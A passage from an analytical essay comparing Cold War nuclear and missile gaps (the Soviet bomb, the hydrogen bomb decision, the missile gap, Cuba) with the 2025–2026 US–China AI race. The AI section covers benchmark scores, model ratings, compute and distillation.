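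The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made between three and five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no plausible use outside a nuclear programme. By one calculation, it was enough to produce 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts discounted this evidence because they did not think the Soviet Union had enough ore to make that much uranium, but it was already mining usable ore in the Urals.

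Steury thinks confidence in the export controls probably helped push the forecast date for a Soviet bomb back to 1953. Washington could make the same mistake about AI if it judged China's progress by the number of chips that today's export controls are supposed to let through. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew from the start that a bomb would work.

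### What each side did while the lead was wide

The pace of the American military build-up in the late 1940s seems to have depended more on hostility with the Soviet Union than on the size of the American nuclear lead. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million by mid-1947, and added only four bombs to its stockpile that year. Its lead may partly explain this, but the Soviet Union and Britain demobilised too, and technical trouble with reactors held back American bomb production. When relations with Moscow worsened in 1948, the United States built 43 bombs in a year, although the Soviet Union still had none.

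Holloway thinks the monopoly also gave American leaders the confidence to sign the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, which committed the United States to defending Western Europe.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed. As with Haldane's mission to Berlin in 1912, a wide lead did not make the trailing state more willing to sign an agreement.

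Stalin responded to the American lead two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima by turning the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. He put it under a committee led by Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police. The war had devastated the country, and the project missed the government's target date by 20 months.

The hurry to build a Soviet bomb harmed workers and villagers. When the first large plutonium reactor, in the Urals, broke down early in 1949, workers took out the irradiated uranium and later reloaded it, because there was too little fresh uranium to replace it. Many received large doses of radiation. The plant also poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which supplied water to villages downstream. However, most of this waste entered the river in 1950 and 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. The country still had far fewer bombs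 than the United States then, but its government also used prisoners to build atomic plants, and might have neglected safety whatever the size of the gap.

Holloway concludes that the American monopoly made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise and more cautious about war. American diplomats hoped that the bomb would make Stalin more willing to compromise at a conference in London in September 1945. He became less willing, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. In June 1948 he blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, though they could not carry atomic bombs without modification. Stalin never shot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949, before he had a bomb of his own.

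### The argument for attacking first

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country it did not fully trust.

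Talk of preventive war continued after the Soviet test and grew louder once the Korean War began in June 1950. That August the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Truman's administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

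Truman's government had already considered a surprise attack on the Soviet Union in private. Truman ordered a review of American strategy in January 1950, and a team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department finished it in April. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find one repugnant. It also concluded that bombing would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia.

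In the two-period model of preventive war, a monopoly on a weapon creates a strong motive to attack only if its holder expects the weapon to win the war. For example, if American planners thought their chance of winning was 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.3 per period by fighting, an attack would make sense only if that chance was about to fall by more than 0.7. It could fall by at most 0.6.

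Bad forecasts may also have helped keep the peace. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be most tempted to attack when it wants to preserve a monopoly, but it has to see the monopoly's end coming. American officials thought theirs would probably last until 1953, and they learned otherwise only after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

The United States still had far more bombs, but could expect that advantage to shrink. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that worry about this decline was common at high levels of the government until about 1954. He argues that American leaders avoided a showdown in late 1950 because they thought their forces were too weak, then grew bolder as rearmament took effect. The prospect of decline therefore made them bolder only when they also thought they were strong enough to risk a war.

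*NSC 68* warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years. It recommended that the United States rearm rapidly rather than attack first. The recommendation seemed unrealistic until the Korean War began, but by 1953 the American defence budget had tripled.

### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet government wanted to keep its first atomic test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up, according to the National Security Archive's *JOE-1* (2009). It did not know that American aircraft could detect radioactive debris from the explosion. Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, as the National Security Archive notes elsewhere.

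The reaction Moscow had feared began within two weeks. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss called for an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made American nuclear weapons. The Super would use an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and might be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. Scientists had discussed it since 1942 without finding a workable design.

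The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, within five years, but they unanimously opposed an all-out programme. Six of the eight who took part wanted the United States to promise never to build the Super, because its power had no limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that this restraint would carry little military risk, since the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate even if the Soviet Union used a Super.

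The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, as it had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead at once. In November Truman appointed Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to a committee to advise him. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal did not. The committee's first meeting was so bad-tempered that Acheson avoided another until the day of the decision.

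Supporters of the Super were more active than its opponents. Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter warning that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. He had told John Manley, one of the scientific advisers, that the advisers' report was suicidal. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, Manley said this amounted to a "war-now" philosophy, and McMahon agreed.

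The Joint Chiefs, who were more moderate, said in January 1950 that a crash programme was unnecessary but that the United States should find out quickly whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Truman found this persuasive. He treated their paper as confidential advice, so the scientists whose report it criticised never had a chance to reply.

On 31 January the committee of three met for the second time, agreed on a recommendation and went straight to the White House. They saw Truman at about 12:35, for seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. According to an account by Acheson's assistant, quoted in The New York Review of Books article, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when everyone nodded, said there was no choice.

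### Options that nobody examined

The short meeting is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because Truman had made up his mind by 19 January. His government had debated the question for almost four months, and the commission's staff had studied costs, materials and possible targets. They found in one paper that hydrogen bombs would devastate hardly more area than atomic bombs made with the same resources, unless the hydrogen bombs were very large.

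Even so, the decision was rushed, because officials left out options and checks that they had time for. Nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's proposal into a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. Bundy thinks a ban was the best chance to prevent the weapon and regrets that nobody put it to Truman, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted it.

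No one worked out how dangerous it would be to wait, either. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still kept up. Bundy finds this convincing as a technical argument but thinks no president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

Some of the missing work was scientific. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations showed that the planned design needed far too much tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out. Bethe said scientists could have done these calculations earlier because the data were available. The design that eventually worked came from a new idea in 1951.

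Truman also approved work on the hydrogen bomb before the government had completed studies that could have informed the decision. He commissioned the strategic review that became *NSC 68* on the same day, and the CIA's assessment of what the Soviet atomic bomb meant for American security, which Lobner describes, is dated 6 April 1950, more than two months later. An early draft of the recommendation had put off any decision on producing the weapon until scientists knew whether it was feasible, but Johnson had that clause removed.

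### The size of the lead or the surprise

The United States had a larger lead in atomic bombs in January 1950 than two years earlier, so a government that hurried only when its lead was small would have had no reason to hurry. But its lead in hydrogen bombs was unknown and might have been zero. The General Advisory Committee thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. That forecast was hard to rely on, because the official forecast for the Soviet atomic bomb had just proved almost four years too late. The early Soviet atomic bomb therefore made officials fear that the United States was only level, or even behind, on the hydrogen bomb, the next weapon that would matter.

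The Klaus Fuchs case is better evidence that surprise speeds up decisions. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed in London on 27 January that he had spied for the Soviet Union. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to affect Truman's decision on 31 January, and the commissioners learned of it only on 2 February. Two generals then concluded that the Soviet Union might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had thought. On 24 February Johnson asked for an all-out programme. The Joint Chiefs, who had seen no need for one in January, supported him, and Truman agreed in early March.

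American beliefs about the balance between the two countries had changed in those six weeks much more than the balance itself. The new fear was largely mistaken, because Fuchs could only have passed on the design that failed, and Bethe wrote that following it would have wasted a great deal of Soviet effort.

Domestic political pressure hurried Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb. A senator had mentioned the secret weapon on television in November, and by mid-January newspapers were reporting the dispute over it. Acheson said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. Hewlett and Duncan recount that Truman told Lilienthal a quiet examination would have been possible without the senator's remark. The communist victory in China and other shocks added to the pressure. The Soviet test had put the hydrogen bomb on the agenda, but the United States might have taken a year to decide if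 its politicians had been less frightened.

Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) stresses how little each government knew about the other's programme. Truman correctly assumed that the Soviet Union would try to build a hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists already knew that such weapons might be possible, and Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated. American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them, so Truman's decision to pursue the bomb may have been correct even though it was rushed.

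The end of the monopoly seems to have changed Stalin's behaviour less than Truman's. On 24 September 1949, the day after Truman's announcement of the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to invade the South. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China was a more important reason than the bomb, since by the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had made only enough plutonium for its second and third weapons.

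The United States tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed three years later. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, had wanted to postpone the first test, partly because he thought it would help the Soviet programme. Hirsch and Mathews argue that he was right, because the fallout could have shown Soviet scientists that the Americans had succeeded by compressing the fuel. Soviet weapons scientists later denied this, saying they had been unable to collect and analyse the debris properly in 1952.

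## The missile gap and the Cuban missile crisis, 1957–1962

American intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. In the late 1950s they made the opposite mistake and forecast hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union had only a handful. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was well ahead.

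In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket of the same type. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe the launch as a psychological shock to the American public. The United States had not yet flown an ICBM over its full range.

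### Forecasts of a Soviet lead

*The Soviet ICBM Program*, a CIA paper finished in December 1957, predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first ten ICBMs ready to fire sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It projected that the total could reach 100 one year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten.

Later forecasts were lower but still much too high. The table compares the forecasts that the intelligence agencies agreed on in February 1960 with the true numbers. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) took the true numbers from later analysis of the Soviet programme.

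| Date | Actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and analysts accepted this as fact in a CIA paper that June. They also saw the Soviet Union repeatedly testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed it would build many. But the SS-6 was huge and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

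Several signs suggested that the forecasts were wrong. Between November 1958 and August 1959 the Soviet Union made 15 test flights, while a panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30. American analysts examined about 95 suspected launch areas and could confirm only the test range. They also calculated that a large programme would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had found signs of a workforce that size. The Air Force replied that the evidence was in places the United States had not photographed. This was hard to disprove, especially after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and the flights over its territory stopped.

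The forecasts also tended to suit the interests of whoever made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200, and the director of the CIA chose 400. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate forecasts, so a shortage of facts does not fully explain the American errors.

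The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September, satellites had covered more than half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. That month's intelligence estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for current launchers to between 10 and 25. The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

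The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most within range of Western Europe. The Soviet Union therefore had many missiles, but very few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

### Decisions made in the belief of being behind

A month after Sputnik, a panel named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. Eisenhower's advisers had asked the panel to study ways of protecting civilians, such as fallout shelters, but it was more worried about an attack on American bombers. It warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy nearly all of them on the ground, and called the next two years critical.

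The panel wanted the United States to:

- keep bombers ready to take off within seven to 22 minutes
- raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600
- raise the planned number of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240, and put some overseas by late 1958.

These and other military measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and protecting civilians would cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

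Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, which shows that a government can avoid panicking even when it believes its rival may be pulling ahead. The U-2 flights had made him doubt the worst forecasts, but he couldn't answer his critics without revealing the flights. He did approve some of the measures, and several remained in place after the fear that prompted them had passed.

The overseas missile deployments were the hardest to reverse. In December 1957 the United States offered intermediate-range missiles to its NATO allies. Italy agreed to take 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. These missiles stood above ground and were easy to destroy, so they were most useful to a country that fired first. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depended on how many weapons would survive an attack, and complained that the United States was confusing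 deterrence with matching its enemy's ability to strike first.

Eisenhower also had doubts, and when his advisers discussed placing missiles in Greece in 1959, he remarked that the United States would be gravely concerned if Mexico or Cuba received missiles from the communists. John F. Kennedy's government considered cancelling the Jupiter deployment in Turkey in 1961, but Turkey objected, and officials feared that withdrawal would look weak after Khrushchev had threatened Kennedy over Berlin. The missiles in Turkey became ready to fire between late 1961 and the spring of 1962, when US officials already knew that there was no missile gap.

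Putting bombers on alert was a better idea, because bombers that could escape an attack were useful however many missiles the Soviets had. By 1960 a third of the force could take off within about 15 minutes, and Kennedy raised the share to half. But the Air Force also began keeping some armed bombers in the air. In January 1961 one broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. The Air Force ended these routine flights only in 1968, after two more crashes scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland.

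Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. His deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House. Kennedy still doubled production capacity for the new Minuteman ICBM that spring.

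In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric recalls that the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles and then for 2,000. After months of argument, McNamara settled on 1,000. Gilpatric thought the Air Force was acting partly out of fear that the US Navy, which was putting missiles on submarines, would overtake it. The missile gap had helped to start the build-up, but rivalry between the American armed services kept it going without a gap.

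### The end of Khrushchev's bluff

Khrushchev had used his supposed missile strength to press the Western powers to leave West Berlin. In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and the United States called up reservists. On 21 October, with Kennedy's approval, Gilpatric gave a speech meant to warn Khrushchev over Berlin and reassure America's allies. In excerpts printed in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many other weapons. He also said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

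Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so he could no longer make up for the shortage by pretending to have more.

American officials had feared a Soviet first strike when they thought they were behind, but once they learned they were ahead, some considered launching one themselves. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum written six weeks before Gilpatric's speech, Carl Kaysen of Kennedy's staff criticised the existing nuclear war plan because it was designed mainly for retaliation. He suggested preparing a small surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces in case fighting over Berlin got out of hand, and thought it might kill fewer than a million Soviet civilians. Kennedy asked his generals about such an attack but did not adopt the idea.

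### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed placing nuclear missiles secretly in Cuba, which had become a Soviet ally after Fidel Castro's revolution. The plan was for 40 launchers, 24 for medium-range missiles and 16 for intermediate-range ones. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, so the plan would roughly double its land-based launchers that could hit the United States. Sending missiles to Cuba was also much quicker than building ICBMs, because the Soviet Union already had hundreds of medium-range missiles.

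Historians disagree about how much this mattered to Khrushchev. He said in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba, though he added that the missiles would even up the balance of power. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was still sabotaging Cuban targets and plotting against Castro, so he had reason to fear another invasion. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, give considerable weight to the aim of protecting Cuba in *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997).

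But Khrushchev could have protected Cuba with Soviet troops, short-range weapons and a public treaty, without missiles that could reach most of the United States. Castro later said he had accepted the missiles mainly to strengthen the communist bloc, and would have preferred to announce the agreement openly.

In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow think Khrushchev also wanted to force a settlement in Berlin. He had told Western officials that he would return to the subject after the American elections in November, which was also when he planned to reveal the missiles. The records of the Soviet leadership's meetings contain less direct evidence for this motive.

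The Soviet nuclear deficit best explains why Khrushchev chose these particular missiles, and the danger to Cuba helps explain the place and the timing. The deficit was about to grow, because the first Minutemen were due to enter service later in 1962. Seven months passed between Gilpatric's speech and Khrushchev's decision, so the speech alone can't explain it. But in *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his memoir, Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on a draft of the speech, accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

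The Soviet leadership rushed the decision, approving the plan in principle within days, although Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko says he warned Khrushchev that it would cause a political explosion in the United States. The plan depended on hiding dozens of large missiles from American aircraft, and a Soviet marshal who visited Cuba reported that palm trees would help to conceal them. No one seems to have prepared for the Americans finding the missiles early.

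### Thirteen days

The United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,300, a ratio of nearly eight to one. McNamara later estimated the ratio at 17 to one for warheads that could reach the other country. The American lead didn't prevent the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, and the Soviet wish to narrow that lead helped cause it.

A U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th. By that evening he was saying the United States would certainly destroy the missiles from the air. Gilpatric told WGBH that he and McNamara had lunch after one of the early meetings and decided to look for something less drastic than an air strike.

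Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week. The Air Force said it could not promise to destroy every missile, and the group gradually moved towards a naval blockade, which would give Khrushchev time to back down. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

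Kennedy and his advisers had a week to deliberate because the U-2 found the missiles before most were ready to fire and because the news did not leak, not because of the American nuclear lead. The extra time may have prevented a nuclear war. The CIA thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion.

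Even so, the two leaders did not fully control their forces. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy had also promised privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey. The Jupiters had helped to provoke the crisis, and the United States had finally removed them by April 1963.

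During the crisis, messages between the leaders took hours to send, translate and decode, and Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. The hotline could help leaders clear up an accident such as the stray U-2, but it would not have removed Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles.

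### Whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis

People drew opposite lessons from the outcome. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence* credits America's strategic advantage with keeping the conflict from growing. Six of Kennedy's senior advisers, including McNamara and Gilpatric, wrote in 1982 that the crisis had shown how little nuclear superiority mattered. They considered America's advantage in ordinary ships, aircraft and troops near Cuba decisive. This crisis alone can't show which advantage mattered more, because the United States had both.

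Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 cases of nuclear states facing each other in a crisis. States with the larger arsenal were more likely to win, even after allowing for differences in conventional strength. The 52 cases represent only 26 confrontations, because each is counted once for each side.

Kroenig's explanation comes from the theory of brinkmanship, in which each side lets the danger of nuclear war rise until the other gives way. Suppose that giving way costs a state *S*, that nuclear war would cost it *C*, and that it will get what it wants if it stands firm and war doesn't break out. It should then stand firm as long as the chance of war is below

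$$p^{*} = \frac{S}{C}.$$

If the stake is worth 1 unit to both sides and a war would do 5 units of harm to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, the stronger state can accept a 20% chance of war and the weaker one only 10%. The weaker state should therefore back down first.

This argument holds only if war would cost one side much more than the other. Robert Jervis thought superiority meant little once both sides could destroy each other, and Kroenig wrote his later book to answer Jervis's work, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. If war would cost one side 95 and the other 100, the acceptable risks are 1.05% and 1%, which are practically the same. Kennedy's position in 1962 was somewhere between these examples. According to the September 1961 estimate, the few Soviet ICBMs were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces but a grave one to a number of cities.

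In the same issue of the journal as Kroenig's article, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reported that nuclear weapons did not help states make successful threats. They studied about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from the other side. Threats by nuclear states worked 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons. Having a larger arsenal made no clear difference.

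The studies partly answer different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change, often against countries with no nuclear weapons. Kroenig looked at confrontations between nuclear states and also counted successful defence as winning. A nuclear advantage could therefore help a state resist a challenge without helping it seize something new. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, repeated two prominent studies and found that the results changed with how the balance was measured. Logan adds that governments often have poor information about each other's forces and judge the balance inconsistently.

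If Kroenig is right, a state with a large lead is more willing to risk disaster in a crisis because it expects to suffer less. This counts against the claim that a large lead calms the leader. The weaker state may back down in the end, but in 1962 the Soviet Union had already taken an enormous risk to improve its position.

### A small lead and an unknown one

Between 1957 and 1961 the American lead was large, but Washington acted as if it might be small or negative because it was unsure how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 Soviet ICBMs to 700. Matching the highest forecast would have required 700 missiles, although the real number turned out to be 91. A government that knew it was only ten missiles behind could have caught up by building ten. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an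 arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Sarah Kreps worries about a similar problem in AI, a long period of ambiguity. A state that can't measure a lead has to prepare for the worst case, its armed services can choose the estimate that suits them, and its rival can bluff.

Better information ended the American fear of a missile gap, but the danger remained, because the same information showed Kaysen that a first strike might work and left Khrushchev unable to bluff about his missiles. It might have been safer for the United States to tell Khrushchev privately what it knew, though reassuring its allies would then have been harder.

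The Soviet Union then built the missiles that Khrushchev had boasted about, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts during that build-up had usually been too low.

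## The United States and China in AI, 2025–2026

American officials can download and test many of China's best AI models, whereas their predecessors in 1960 couldn't see the Soviet missiles they argued about. Even so, estimates of the American lead in the autumn of 2026 ranged from a 3% difference in test scores to two years. The measured gap changed during 2025 and 2026 while both governments were making decisions about AI, so those decisions offer a rough test of whether a narrow gap makes governments hasty.

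### A record-low gap and a wide one

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, the American lead ended at about that time. Business Today reports that Stanford's researchers found R1 briefly level with the best American model in February 2025, that the two countries had traded first place several times since, and that Anthropic's top model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

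Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, uses the LiveBench test to measure the gap between Chinese and US models. Chinese models were 9% behind in May 2026 and 6% behind in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to 3% when DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September. Mint reports scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. DeepSeek still ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

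The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. By late November, the Artificial Analysis scores reported by Tom's Hardware were 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, which is 28% lower.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index, he uses a fixed early version of one of its scales. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) gives his scores for 3 December, when the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI.

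| Date | Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stanford | Best models | Briefly level |
| March 2026 | Stanford | Best models | US ahead by 2.7% |
| April 2026 | US government | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | US ahead by about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | US ahead by 9% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | US ahead by 6% |
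| September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench scores | US ahead by 3% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Current index | US 65, China 47 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Fixed early index | Best closed model 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 |

The change of test accounts for most of the apparent swing in the table, where China catches up and then falls far behind within two months.

### How the gap can look closed and wide at once

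CAISI rates AI models much as chess federations rate players. A 200-point advantage triples a model's odds of solving a task. If *a* is the model's rating and *d* the difficulty of the task on the same scale, its chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1+3^{-(a-d)/200}}.$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 had 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. What that does to a test score depends on how hard the test is:

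| DeepSeek V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 1% | 11% | 10 |

The two models are equally far apart in every row, but the gap looks small on tasks that are easy for both or too hard for both.

The real scores show much the same pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the best models have nearly mastered, GPT-5.5 got 96% and DeepSeek V4 got 90%. On PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 got 78% and DeepSeek V4 got 44%.

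On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI has an interest in the result, since NIST, its parent agency, gives it a role in securing "American leadership in AI", but its method is more convincing than a developer's selection. It committed to a list of tests before it saw the results, included two whose questions were not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

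Percentage differences in scores can also make a lead look smaller than it is in time. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 two weeks later. The difference is only 6%, but it equals eight months of progress at the frontier's previous rate of 14 points a year. Each point has since come to represent less time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026, which suggests that the frontier was rising by roughly 24 points a year.

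The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. A trailing company looks closest on the day it releases a model, then falls back until its next release. On its release day, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. Anthropic then released a better model. Raschka also dates each gap from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which tends to make the gap look shorter. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's progress and measure the distance between the lines.

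The United States is much further ahead in computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Individual sites differ by a similar amount. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

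On past trends, a 16-fold advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation lets China close about half of that lead, leaving a gap of six or seven months, in line with most estimates. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months because American companies wait longer to release their best models.

China can be close in models while far behind in chips because copying through distillation makes up much of the difference. The US lead could widen quickly if the copying stopped, even if no Chinese lab got any worse. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

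### What the two governments believed

President Trump thought the American lead was wider than any of these tests showed. On 26 September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That is almost exactly the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. Trump concluded from this lead that the United States should share less with China and should not be "putting on brakes".

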